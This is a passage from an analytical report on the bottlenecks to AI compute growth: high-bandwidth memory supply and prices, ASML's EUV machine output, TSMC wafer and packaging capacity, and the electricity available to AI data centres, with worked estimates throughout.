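1. A memory maker prints DRAM dies on wafers, leaving room for vertical connections.
2. It etches holes through the silicon and fills them with metal.
3. It thins the dies and stacks them, usually 8 or 12 high, on a base die that exchanges data with the processor.
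4. It tests the stack and ships it for packaging beside a processor.

A wafer yields fewer bits as HBM than as ordinary DRAM because the vertical connections and the circuits that drive them take up area that could hold memory cells. HBM4's additional connections make the die even larger, according to TrendForce's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%* (2025). Stacking also reduces yield. If each of 12 layers has a 99% chance of joining correctly, only 89% of stacks work, and each failed stack wastes good dies.

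S&P Global (2026) points out that HBM and ordinary DRAM come from the same production lines. If a bit of HBM takes three times the wafer area of an ordinary bit, a manufacturer gives up three gigabytes of ordinary memory for each gigabyte of HBM it makes. This tradeoff is why demand for AI chips has also raised the price of memory for phones and PCs.

Memory makers cannot rely on denser chips either. Ma and Patterson note that DRAM makers used to quadruple the capacity of a die every three to six years, but that quadrupling it from the 8 gigabits of 2014 will take more than ten. Capacity per die is therefore growing by less than 15% a year.

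### Prices, contracts and the shortage

SK Hynix of South Korea has about 57% of the HBM market, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*. The other two large producers are Samsung and the American company Micron.

HBM prices were slow to reflect the shortage because suppliers negotiate them once a year, as TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) explains. Ordinary DRAM prices rose first. TrendForce's *HBM Market Outlook* (2026) reports that in early 2026 a wafer of HBM brought in less revenue than a wafer of ordinary server memory. Suppliers therefore had good reason to ask for much higher HBM prices in 2027.

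Samsung asked major customers for about $4 per gigabit of HBM4, compared with about $1.50 for the previous generation, according to 凤凰网's *三星HBM4报价超前代3倍* (2026). The $4 price was an opening offer. At that price, Rubin's 288 GB of HBM would cost about $9,200, compared with $3,500 at the previous generation's price. Forecasts of the rise in average HBM prices for 2027 ranged from just over 50%, from analysts TrendForce cited in August, to 121%, from TrendForce itself. The higher forecast partly reflects the switch to the more expensive HBM4.

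By the end of October, SK Hynix had agreed 2027 prices and volumes with its main customers and Samsung had sold its whole 2027 supply, 이 reported for the Korean news agency Newspim (*삼성·SK하이닉스, HBM 가격 협상력 확인*). Neither company disclosed the price increase. AMD said it was arranging to share the higher costs with its customers.

The Korea Times' *SK hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026) reports that SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, said in August 2026 that he expected the memory shortage to last through the end of 2030. The company repeated the warning in October. SK Hynix profits when customers expect scarcity and sign long contracts, so its warnings alone are weak evidence.

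Construction dates support the earlier part of the forecast. Samsung's next large memory factory and Micron's HBM plant in Hiroshima are both due in 2028, and SK Hynix plans to start volume production in Indiana in the third quarter of 2029. Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, said in March that wafer supply was more than 20% below demand and that adding wafers takes at least four to five years.

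The later years depend on demand, which is harder to predict. Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, reports that the company has long-term agreements for more than half of its capacity, but only for 2027 and 2028. Its shares had fallen by about half from their mid-year peak because investors feared that AI spending would slow. If it did, the shortage could end well before 2030.

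### What the shortage means for compute growth

TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) forecasts that HBM shipments, measured in bits, will grow 50 to 60% in 2027. AI computing power sold has been growing 2.5-fold a year. Both rates can hold in 2027 only if chips do more computing with each gigabyte of HBM.

Chip companies have been increasing compute per gigabyte of memory, but not fast enough. Rubin has 3.6 times as much memory as the H100, which has 80 GB of HBM, and 8.8 times its 8-bit peak speed. Peak speed per gigabyte therefore rose about 2.5-fold in four years, or 25% a year. At that pace, the forecast HBM supply for 2027 would support 1.9 to 2 times as much new compute as in 2026. To sustain 2.5-fold annual growth, chip companies would have to use less memory per chip than the trend implies.

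Nvidia originally planned to use memory stacks of 12 layers in Rubin Ultra, its next version of Rubin, and TrendForce reports that it is now also evaluating stacks of 8. Using fewer layers reduces a stack's capacity but doesn't change the number of connections, so the possible bandwidth stays the same.

In the earlier example, a Rubin chip with 8 layers instead of 12 would have 192 GB and room for 92 users. It would produce 9,200 tokens per second, 27% fewer than with 12 layers. But the same number of memory dies would equip 1.5 times as many chips, which together would produce 10% more tokens. The extra output would require 50% more processors and the packaging and power for them.

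### Which designs reduce the need for memory

| Design change | DRAM needed for the same work | Where demand moves |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits per stored number | Less | Nowhere |
| Model held entirely in on-chip memory | Little or none | Processor wafers |
| Arithmetic inside the memory dies | As many bits, on more wafers | Memory wafers |
| Arithmetic in a custom base die | The same | Logic wafers for base dies |
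| Parameters held in stacked flash | Less | Flash wafers |

**Using fewer bits per number** is the only change here that reduces the demand for memory without creating another demand for silicon. Halving the bits halves the space a model takes up and the data the chip reads. Gholami and colleagues find it relatively easy to store finished models at 4 bits with little loss of accuracy, but much harder to go lower. Since the newest chips already use 4-bit parameters, there may be more to gain from using fewer bits in the caches. If the 1 GB caches in the example shrank to 0.5 GB, the chip could serve 376 users and produce about 25,000 tokens per second, twice as many as before.

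Developers can similarly reduce memory use during training by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. According to Gholami and colleagues, this cuts memory use by up to a factor of five but requires 20% more arithmetic. The tradeoff is worthwhile when memory is scarcer than arithmetic capacity.

**On-chip memory** is much faster than HBM but takes up far more space. Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 specs breakdown* lists Nvidia's Groq 3 chip with about 500 MB of on-chip memory and about 80 TB per second of bandwidth. Holding the 100 GB model would take 200 of these chips. New manufacturing processes will not reduce that number much, because on-chip memory cells have almost stopped shrinking. Ma and Patterson recall that the chip companies Groq and Cerebras both started with only on-chip memory and later had to add external DRAM as models grew.

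Adding somewhat more on-chip memory to an ordinary GPU would only slightly reduce how much parameter data it reads from off-chip memory. One gigabyte would hold 1% of the example model and avoid about 1% of that reading when serving one user.

**Arithmetic near the data** saves energy and can raise bandwidth, but it doesn't reduce the memory needed to store the model. Ma and Patterson estimate that putting small processors inside the memory dies gives 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt. The processors take area from the memory cells, so each wafer holds fewer bits. Each processor works on only 32 to 64 megabytes, so programmers would have to split the 100 GB model into at least 1,500 pieces that rarely exchange data.

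Ma and Patterson prefer to keep the arithmetic on separate dies close to the memory. One option is a custom base die, which adds arithmetic circuits to the chip at the bottom of an HBM stack. Bandwidth stays the same, but power falls by a factor of two to three because the data travel a shorter distance. The main difficulty is heat, since the memory dies sit on top. AI-driven chip design could directly help with the base die, which is a logic chip with its own circuits and layout, but it cannot increase the supply of DRAM wafers needed for the memory dies.

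**High-bandwidth flash** stacks the kind of memory phones use for storage. Ma and Patterson estimate 512 GB per stack, about ten times as much as HBM4, at a similar reading speed. Flash wears out with repeated writing and takes microseconds to begin a read, so Ma and Patterson would use it for parameters and keep the caches in DRAM. *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied flash as a main memory for both reading and writing. It found that flash could let each system serve more users with fewer GPUs, but only if it reads about as fast as HBM and lasts through far more writes than it does now.

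## Counting the chips that factories can make

Processors and HBM both depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML makes. A forecaster can therefore estimate the largest possible output of AI chips by counting these machines. ASML's plans would raise the number in use by about 25% a year through 2028. AI chip production can grow faster than that for a few years by taking over capacity that now serves phones and PCs.

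### Machines shipped and machines in use

ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. In July 2026, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at about 65. It planned to add 30% for 2027, which would bring capacity to about 85 machines, and was investigating another 30% for 2028, which would bring it to about 110.

By October, ASML said this output would not fully meet demand in either year, and it is now looking for ways to go beyond the 30% increase for 2028. Some customers already want to order machines for 2029 and 2030. Companies that expect a shortage have good reason to order early, so these requests may exceed what they will need.

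Production capacity grows more slowly than shipments because each year's new machines add to those chipmakers already own. SemiAnalysis founder Patel estimates in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines in March 2026. The table starts from 275 machines at the beginning of 2026 and assumes chipmakers retire none.

| Year | Machines shipped | Growth in shipments | Machines at year-end | Growth in machines |
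|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 48% | 340 | 24% |
| 2027 | 85 | 30% | 425 | 25% |
| 2028 | 110 | 30% | 535 | 26% |

If shipments then stayed at 110, the number of machines would grow by only 21% in 2029. New machines also take months to start work because ASML takes each one apart for transport, then reassembles and tests it at the customer's factory.

Faster machines add some capacity. A model due in early 2027 will expose up to 260 wafers an hour, compared with 230 for the current one. If every machine shipped in 2027 were the new model and all the others ran at 230, capacity would grow 28% that year instead of 25%. ASML also sells upgrades for machines already in factories, which need no extra floor space. If owners also sped up half of their existing machines by the same 13%, total growth would be about 35%. The upgrades would be a one-time gain, and the real stock includes older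 models that start from lower speeds.

### From machines to chips

Patel estimates how many EUV machines it takes to supply one gigawatt of data-centre capacity a year with Nvidia's Rubin chips. An exposure here means one pass of a whole wafer through the machine.

1. A gigawatt needs about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm. Each goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million exposures.
2. Another 6,000 wafers at 5 nm and 170,000 wafers of memory bring the total to about 2 million.
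3. A machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes 75 × 0.9 × 8,760, or about 590,000, exposures a year.
4. Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to 3.5.

Memory accounts for a large share of EUV exposures. SK Hynix plans five EUV layers in its newest memory chips, according to *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026* (Chen, 2026). At five exposures each, 170,000 memory wafers need 850,000 exposures, more than 40% of the 2 million total. A shortage of EUV machines would therefore restrict the supply of HBM as well as processors.

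The least certain input is the speed of 75 wafers an hour, a third of the advertised 230. At the advertised speed, 1.1 machines would be enough for a gigawatt. Chen finds indirect support for a low figure in an order for about 40 machines that SK Hynix disclosed in March 2026, since the company would need fewer if they were much faster. He assumes half of them will serve a planned expansion of 100,000 wafers a month. With five layers per wafer, each of those 20 machines would have to expose 25,000 wafers a month, or about 43 an hour if it runs 80% of the time.

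Chen's inference depends on one order and his guess about how SK Hynix will use it. The company could also be buying machines for later expansions. Still, both estimates are far below the advertised speed, and Chen plausibly suggests that this is because chipmakers expose each wafer to more light than the rating assumes.

The number of chips per wafer comes from another SemiAnalysis estimate. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) calculates that TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubins, or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7 chips, if it switched a quarter of its 3 nm smartphone wafers to AI. A quarter is about 109,000 wafers, so each wafer is enough for 6.4 Rubins or 14 TPUs.

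At that rate, 55,000 wafers are enough for about 350,000 Rubins, and one EUV machine can support production of about 100,000 Rubins a year, including their memory. Each Rubin has 8.8 times the peak 8-bit performance of an H100, so one machine's yearly output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s.

A calculation from the size of the processor alone gives a much higher number. The usual approximation for the number of dies that fit on a wafer is:

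Dies per wafer ≈ πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A)

In this formula, d is the wafer's usable diameter and A is the area of a die. The second term subtracts the incomplete dies at the edge. A wafer with a usable diameter of 294 mm fits about 60 dies of 800 mm², enough for 30 Rubins with two dies each. If 70% of the dies work and packaging succeeds 95% of the time, a wafer yields about 20 Rubins, three times the SemiAnalysis figure. Both rates are within Epoch AI's ranges.

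Much of the difference probably comes from the other 3 nm chips in a Rubin system, which Chiam and colleagues list as central processors (CPUs), switches and the chips that drive the optical links. Low yields early in production could explain some of the rest. A forecaster who divides the wafer supply by the area of the AI processor alone could overestimate output threefold.

If all 535 machines in use at the end of 2028 were used to make Rubins, they could supply about 153 GW a year. Patel expects about 700 machines in 2030, enough for 200 GW, and points out that AI will not get all of them. He made that forecast before ASML announced its July plan, and he assumed ASML would ship only slightly more than 100 machines a year by the end of the decade. If ASML reaches 110 a year in 2028 and stays there, the total in 2030 is 755, only 8% above Patel's forecast.

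Patel's ratio applies only to Rubin. A later process may need more exposures per wafer, while a better design gets more computing from each wafer.

### How quickly TSMC can add capacity

Epoch AI estimates wafer output by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer and adding about 10% for other manufacturers. It estimates that the world's output of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers rose from about 2.5 million in 2024 to 3.8 million in 2025, an increase of 53%. The method assumes constant prices, so it counts any price increase as extra wafers. SemiAnalysis estimates slightly fewer 3 nm wafers for 2025.

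Packaging capacity has grown quickly too. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity will reach 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. If capacity rises steadily through each year, average capacity will be about 58% higher in 2026 than in 2025.

The four largest designers of AI chips used 98 to 99% of CoWoS packaging capacity around the beginning of 2025 but only 83 to 86% in the rest of the year. Chiam and colleagues agree that the packaging shortage has eased, and note that other companies can do some of the packaging. They consider the supply of TSMC's 3 nm wafers one of the tightest limits on AI chips in 2026.

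TSMC's investment budget for 2026 is $60 to 64 billion, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Advanced processes get 70 to 80% of it, while packaging, testing, masks and some smaller items share 10 to 20%. In October, TSMC raised its forecast of sales growth for the year to 44% but left the budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

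TSMC's spending is running behind that budget. It spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. To reach even the bottom of its range, it would have to spend about $19 billion in the last quarter, 40% more than in the third. Analysts expect spending to rise further in 2027, to an average of $75 billion, and UBS forecasts $90 billion.

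张 (2026) reports in *台积电法说会* that TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way worldwide. The building for its second Arizona fab is complete, and TSMC is installing machines for production in the third quarter of 2027. An additional 3 nm fab in Tainan should start in the first half of 2028. TSMC also expects its capacity for 2 nm processes to more than double in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026).

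Estimates of how long it takes to build a fab vary because they cover different work. Patel gives two to three years for construction. Epoch AI earlier estimated four to five years for a new leading-edge fab. TSMC gives five to seven years for a new generation of technology, from the start of development through construction to high-volume production. By Patel's estimate, a fab that TSMC starts now would not be ready until late 2028 or 2029.

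TSMC can get some wafers sooner from its existing buildings. It is converting 5 nm machines to 3 nm production, although this reduces its 5 nm capacity. It also shares work between fabs that use different processes. Chiam and colleagues expect its 3 nm lines to run above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. They conclude that for two years TSMC cannot add enough capacity to meet demand, mainly because it lacks clean rooms, the dust-free halls that house the machines.

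TSMC told investors in July that it saw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans, because it works them out with equipment suppliers well in advance. ASML's October warning may be consistent with this. TSMC may get every machine it has planned for while other chipmakers wait, but it would have trouble expanding much faster than planned.

### AI's share of the wafers

The number of wafers available for AI is:

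AI wafers = total wafers × AI's share

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used 7.1% of advanced processor wafers in 2024 and about 10% in 2025. Total output of these wafers rose 53% over the same period, so the number used by the four designers rose about 2.2-fold. A separate Epoch AI analysis puts their 2025 share at about 12%.

AI's share of a single process's output can grow much faster. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will use just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Their figures aren't comparable with Epoch AI's because theirs cover only one process and include the CPUs and networking chips in AI data centres. The table combines their estimates with the assumptions that total 3 nm output grows 25% a year and that AI uses all of it from 2028.

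| Year | Total wafers (2026 = 100) | AI's share | AI wafers | Growth in AI wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 60% | 60 | |
| 2027 | 125 | 86% | 108 | 79% |
| 2028 | 156 | 100% | 156 | 45% |
| 2029 | 195 | 100% | 195 | 25% |

Extending the 79% growth of 2027 to 2029 would badly overestimate AI's supply, because once AI has all the wafers, its supply can grow only as fast as total output. AI will reach that limit before it has all the wafers, since phones and other products will keep some of the capacity. TSMC may also prefer a mix of customers. Patel thinks it is more eager to allocate wafers to CPUs than to AI processors because it expects CPU sales to grow more steadily.

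AI designers can repeat the gain when they move to 2 nm, which phone chips used first. Counting EUV machines instead of wafers covers all the processes. Patel expects the United States to add about 20 GW of data-centre capacity in 2026, which would take about 70 machines at Rubin's rate, or a quarter of the 275 in use at the start of the year. This figure is crude because many of the new chips are Blackwells, made on an older process, and other countries are adding capacity too.

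If AI uses about a quarter of the machines, its share can rise at most fourfold. Rising production has been contributing a factor of about 1.85 a year to the growth of AI compute. If the number of machines grows 25% a year, AI's share would have to grow by a factor of 1.85/1.25, or about 1.5, each year to maintain that contribution. At that rate, AI would go from using a quarter of the machines to using all of them in about three and a half years.

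Chipmakers could also use older fabs that do not need EUV. Patel thinks this could happen if compute becomes valuable enough, but he expects the chips to perform worse than their peak speeds suggest. AI models run on many chips at once, and data move far more slowly between chips than within one. With larger transistors, each chip holds less of the model, so more data have to move between chips.

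### Yield learning and the time a wafer takes

Existing fabs can deliver more chips by reducing defects. In the simplest model, defects land on the wafer at random, and the share of dies without any is:

Yield = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

For a die of 8 cm², yield is 45% with 0.1 defects per cm², 67% with 0.05 and 85% with 0.02. Reducing defects fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.02 per cm², therefore nearly doubles the number of good dies. Removing every remaining defect would add only another 17%. Yields of real AI chips are somewhat higher than the formula gives, because designers include spare circuits and switch off faulty ones.

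An engineer who develops AI models for Samsung at one of its American chip factories explains why yield learning, the search for the causes of defects, needs real wafers. A wafer goes through thousands of steps, and a change in one can cause a fault hundreds of steps later. Some faults appear only when the factory runs at full volume, and sensors miss others. He says yield learning for the most advanced chips usually takes one to two years.

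Suppose a fab needs five rounds of changes, each with four months of processing and one month of analysis, for a total of 25 months. If AI made the analysis instant, the work would still take 20 months. AI would save more time by choosing better changes so that the fab needed fewer rounds. Three rounds with instant analysis would take 12 months. Actual fabs start new wafers continuously, so their rounds overlap, but each result still arrives months after the change.

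Processing time affects how soon chips arrive and how fast engineers learn, but it does not set a fab's output. A fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month and takes four months to process each one has 400,000 in progress. If it cut the time to three months, customers would get their chips a month earlier, but the fab would still finish 100,000 wafers a month. To produce more, it would need faster machines or more of them.

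### How much AI office work could speed up expansion

The Samsung engineer estimates how much faster chip production would grow if AI could do all computer-based office work at ten times human speed. He starts from a forecast by SEMI, an industry association, that capacity for chips at 7 nm and below will grow 14% a year. He thinks AI would raise this growth rate by 20 to 30% over the next two to three years, to between 16.8 and 18.2% a year. At those rates, capacity after three years would be 8 to 11% higher than without AI.

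He expects AI to help find defects, design fabs, schedule construction and train technicians. The rest of the work would still take time. ASML's suppliers have to make and test precise components, and he estimates that assembling an EUV machine and setting it up in a fab takes seven to nine months. Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength. New equipment has to run for weeks or months before some faults appear.

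Humanoid robots would not change his estimate much. Advanced fabs already move and process wafers automatically, and people mainly repair the machines. A robot could ruin expensive equipment by fitting the wrong seal, so fabs would test robots for months before relying on them. Technicians are scarce, but new ones can start after eight to ten weeks of training, and he does not regard the shortage as a lasting limit.

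He lists five kinds of evidence that would change his mind:

- Software that predicts yield accurately without test wafers.
- Growth in ASML's output from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years.
- Ways around the physical waiting times, such as concrete that hardens fully in hours.
- A new printing method that needs no EUV machines and that manufacturers can scale up quickly.
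- Cases from other complex industries in which automation removed the need for repeated physical trials.

His text gives ASML's output as about 65 machines a quarter in some places and 65 a year in others. The yearly figure is right, since ASML sold only 17 or 18 machines in the third quarter of 2026. The mistake matters because 65 a quarter would be 260 a year, already above the level that he says would change his mind.

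He acknowledges that the uplift of 20 to 30% is a guess. He is fairly confident about what slows fabs down today but much less so about what advanced AI could do. He does not calculate how much time AI would save at each step, so his list of obstacles supports the direction of his conclusion better than the specific figure.

His starting point also looks too low for AI chips. ASML's plans imply about 25% more EUV machines a year, so ordinary investment may already be producing faster growth than the 18% he expects with AI's help. The two rates are not quite comparable, because he counts capacity at 7 nm and below, and the number of EUV machines can grow faster than the number of wafers if newer processes need more exposures. If AI raised 25% growth by the same proportion he assumes, capacity would grow by 30 to 32.5% a year and after three years would be 12 to 19% higher than without AI.

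### Whether AI and robots could build the machines

The engineer's estimate covers two to three years and treats ASML's suppliers as hard to expand. Over a longer period, AI and robots could also make the components, assemble the machines and build the fabs. Forethought calls this the chip production loop.

ASML's supply chain shows how much work that would involve. Patel describes four main parts of an EUV machine. The light source is made in San Diego, the stage that moves the mask in Connecticut, and the wafer stage and optics in Europe. Each machine contains about 18 extremely precise mirrors, so building 65 machines a year takes nearly 1,200 mirrors. Patel guesses that the optics company Zeiss has fewer than a thousand people on this work, all highly specialised.

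Such skills are hard to expand by hiring, but AI could help if it learned them. Patel also blames part of the shortage on suppliers, who remember earlier slumps and have not tried to expand as much as AI companies want. Money is a smaller obstacle. The 3.5 EUV machines needed for a gigawatt of AI capacity cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt costs about $50 billion, so AI companies could afford to pay much more for the machines.

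ASML's recent plans suggest the limit is partly a matter of choice. In March, Patel expected ASML to make 80 machines in 2027 and slightly more than 100 by 2030, even with an aggressive expansion. Four months later, ASML planned about 85 for 2027 and was considering 110 for 2028. It hoped to meet demand from its existing sites, without new clean rooms, according to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

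Even a much larger increase would take years to affect the total. The table compares ASML's plan with two alternatives, no growth and the engineer's threshold of 200 machines a year (assuming 130 in the year between). The last column uses Patel's 3.5 machines per gigawatt and assumes that every machine is used to make Rubins.

| Machines shipped in 2027 and 2028 | Machines at the end of 2028 | Rubin capacity (GW a year) |
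|---|---|---|
| 65 and 65 | 470 | 134 |
| 85 and 110 (ASML's plan) | 535 | 153 |
| 130 and 200 (the engineer's threshold) | 670 | 191 |

Tripling ASML's output in two years would give the world only 25% more machines than the current plan. The difference would grow to about 40% by the end of 2030 if ASML kept shipping 200 machines a year instead of 110.

Other equipment would have to keep up. A 3 nm wafer goes through about 70 lithography steps, and only 20 use EUV. Most of the others use older deep ultraviolet machines. ASML also plans to raise its capacity to make its most advanced deep ultraviolet machines by 30% in 2027. Fabs also need machines to deposit, etch and inspect each layer, and clean rooms to put them in.

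Robots could work on all of these at once, but some steps have to happen in order. A robot that makes mirror-polishing equipment adds nothing to chip output until someone has polished the mirrors, built an EUV machine around them and installed it in a fab with room for it. Assembly and setup take seven to nine months at today's pace, and the first wafers take another three to five. Even if the mirrors and the fab were ready, the first extra chips would come about a year after assembly began.

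## Counting the electricity

A finished chip adds to compute only when its owner can power it. At the end of 2025, the world's AI data centres could draw about 30 GW, roughly the peak demand of New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At current growth rates, that capacity has to rise about 1.8-fold a year. More efficient chips would lower the requirement only if their owners didn't use the savings to run more computing.

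### The power-growth rule

When all the available power is in use, installed compute equals power times energy efficiency. Next year's compute is therefore this year's, multiplied by the growth in power and by the growth in efficiency. Rearranging gives:

Growth in power = growth in compute / growth in energy efficiency

Growth in compute, efficiency and power is given here as a yearly factor. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as it has on average since 2022, and efficiency grows 1.4-fold, power has to grow 3.3/1.4, or about 2.4-fold. With the slower 2.5-fold growth in compute since 2024, power has to grow about 1.8-fold. Subtracting percentages in the first case (230% less 40%) would wrongly give 190%, or 2.9-fold.

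Measured systems fit the rule fairly well. The growth of performance and efficiency in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* implies that power rose 1.9-fold a year, close to the measured 2.0-fold. In Epoch AI's site-level records, compute at the largest site has grown 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, which implies that efficiency grew about 1.4-fold a year. OpenAI tripled its power in both 2024 and 2025 while its compute grew about fourfold a year, but this case can't test the rule because Epoch AI calculated the compute from the power and the efficiency of the chips.

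The efficiency in the formula is the average over all installed chips, which changes more slowly than the efficiency of the newest chips. If owners running 30 GW of old chips add 20 GW of chips that are 1.4 times as efficient, the average rises by only 16%. If growth is steady, the average eventually improves at the same rate as new chips but lags behind them. After a sudden jump in chip efficiency, the rule underestimates power until enough new chips are installed.

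### What more efficient designs would save

The table applies the rule to different rates of efficiency growth. The last column starts from 30 GW at the end of 2025 and assumes that compute grows 2.5-fold a year.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Power growth if compute grows 2.5-fold | Power growth if compute grows 3.3-fold | AI power at the end of 2028 (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.18-fold (Nvidia, A100 to B300) | 2.1-fold | 2.8-fold | 285 |
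| 1.4-fold (leading chips) | 1.8-fold | 2.4-fold | 171 |
| 1.96-fold (twice that pace) | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold | 62 |
| 2.5-fold | None | 1.3-fold | 30 |

If AI doubled the pace of efficiency gains and compute grew no faster than before, AI data centres would need 62 GW at the end of 2028 instead of 171 GW. But a design that performs more operations per joule usually performs more per wafer too. If AI doubled the pace of both gains, compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year, and power would have to grow 3.4/1.96, or 1.7-fold, which is hardly less than the original 1.8-fold. Power demand depends mostly on the number of wafers that fabs devote to AI, because gains in performance per wafer roughly cancel gains in efficiency.

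AMD's best result with AI help was a 14% gain in efficiency. If a new design made every chip that much more efficient, the same compute would need 12% less power. Demand growing 1.8-fold a year would use up that saving in less than three months.

Improving GPUs also affects only part of the load, since GPUs use about 40% of the power in AI data centres, according to Epoch AI. If AI halved the energy a GPU needs per operation and the rest stayed the same, total energy per operation would fall by about 20%. The actual reduction would be somewhat larger because the GPUs would also need less cooling.

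### New chips in old data centres

Replacing old chips with newer ones raises compute without using more power. At 8-bit precision, Nvidia's Rubin has 8.8 times the peak speed of an H100 and draws about 2.6 times as much power, so the same electricity supports 3.4 times as much computing. At 16-bit precision, it supports only about 1.6 times as much. Both figures hold only if cooling and other equipment take the same share of the power.

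The building may need expensive work first. The power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025 and should rise another fourfold by 2027, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. One rack will then have the same peak power demand as 65 households, and some racks already weigh more than a pick-up truck. A hall built for H100s may lack the wiring, liquid cooling and floor strength that newer racks need.

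New chip generations take over sales within about two years. By January 2026, the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than 10%, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). But sales figures don't show when owners switch off old chips. An owner with spare power has little reason to remove a chip that still earns money. Once power runs short, old chips use electricity that newer ones would turn into more computation.

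Replacing old chips adds little compute when the power supply is growing fast. If power has grown 1.8-fold a year and nobody has retired any chips, those more than four years old use about 10% of the electricity. Replacing all of them with the newest chips would raise total compute by about 13%, a one-time gain equal to less than two months of growth. Replacement would matter much more if the power supply stopped growing, because it would then be the only way to add compute. Total compute could then grow only as fast as the average efficiency of the chips in use.

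### How much electricity data centres use

Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver* reports the IEA's 2025 estimate that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. The IEA's newer figures are 485 TWh for 2025 and a projected 950 TWh for 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity.

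The IEA found that electricity consumption by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, and it expects this consumption to triple by 2030. Kauf's slides for the agency, *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), give 40% growth for conventional data centres over the same period. These growth rates and the totals are enough to estimate the split between AI-focused and conventional data centres.

| Year | All data centres (TWh) | Average power (GW) | AI-focused (TWh, derived) | AI share |
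|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 415 | 47 | 113 | 27% |
| 2025 | 485 | 55 | 169 | 35% |
| 2030 (projected) | 950 | 108 | 508 | 53% |

The split for 2030 agrees with Our World in Data, which has AI centres using about as much as all others by then.

The 169 TWh for 2025 comes to an average of 19 GW, well below Epoch AI's 30 GW. Part of the difference is that Epoch AI estimates capacity at the end of a year of fast growth, while the IEA estimates average use during it. The growth rates are harder to reconcile. Epoch AI found that the stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, which implies that power roughly doubled, while the IEA's figure is 50% growth. Some chips sold in 2025 may have been waiting for installation, and others went into data centres that the IEA doesn't classify as AI-focused.

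The projections differ even more. The IEA projects that electricity use will triple in five years, which is growth of 25% a year. With efficiency improving 1.4-fold a year, that would support compute growth of only about 1.7-fold a year. For compute to grow 2.5-fold a year, average efficiency would have to double every year. The IEA has barely changed its 2030 projection from the 945 TWh it gave in 2025, even though the largest technology companies plan to raise investment by 75% in 2026. It expects shortages of chips and energy equipment to hold back construction until 2030, after which growth may be faster.

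Electricity can run short locally even when national totals look sufficient. The United States used 45% of the world's data-centre electricity in 2024, China 25% and Europe 15%, according to the IEA, and five regional clusters hold nearly half of American capacity.

The largest AI data centers have now reached about a gigawatt, more than the roughly 800 megawatts (MW) that the city of San Diego draws on average. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 first, at about 946 MW. By November, a site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic had overtaken it with about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Both figures cover only the computing hardware, and the whole site usually needs 1.2 to 1.4 times as much power at its peak. Epoch AI says about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so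 the order of the top two sites is uncertain.

The largest planned site is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. Growing from 1,037 to 2,263 MW in about 18 months means doubling every 16 months, slower than the doubling every 10 months since mid-2024. Epoch AI counts only projects already under construction, so a faster or larger project could still appear.

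### Why new supply takes years

Before a large customer or a power plant joins the grid, the operator has to study how it will change the flow of power and whether the grid needs upgrades. Works in Progress, a magazine, argues that the main constraint in the United States is the backlog of these connections rather than a lack of energy. The median wait for a power plant to connect has risen from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months. Data centres in Northern Virginia, the world's largest market, wait up to seven years, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* by CSIS, a think tank in Washington.

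Equipment is scarce too. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, so new buyers face a longer wait. Kauf lists turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines among the bottlenecks for data centres, with waits of up to six years. These waits can be several times as long as the 13 months between Jalapeño's tape-out and its planned first deployment, and better chip design does not shorten them.

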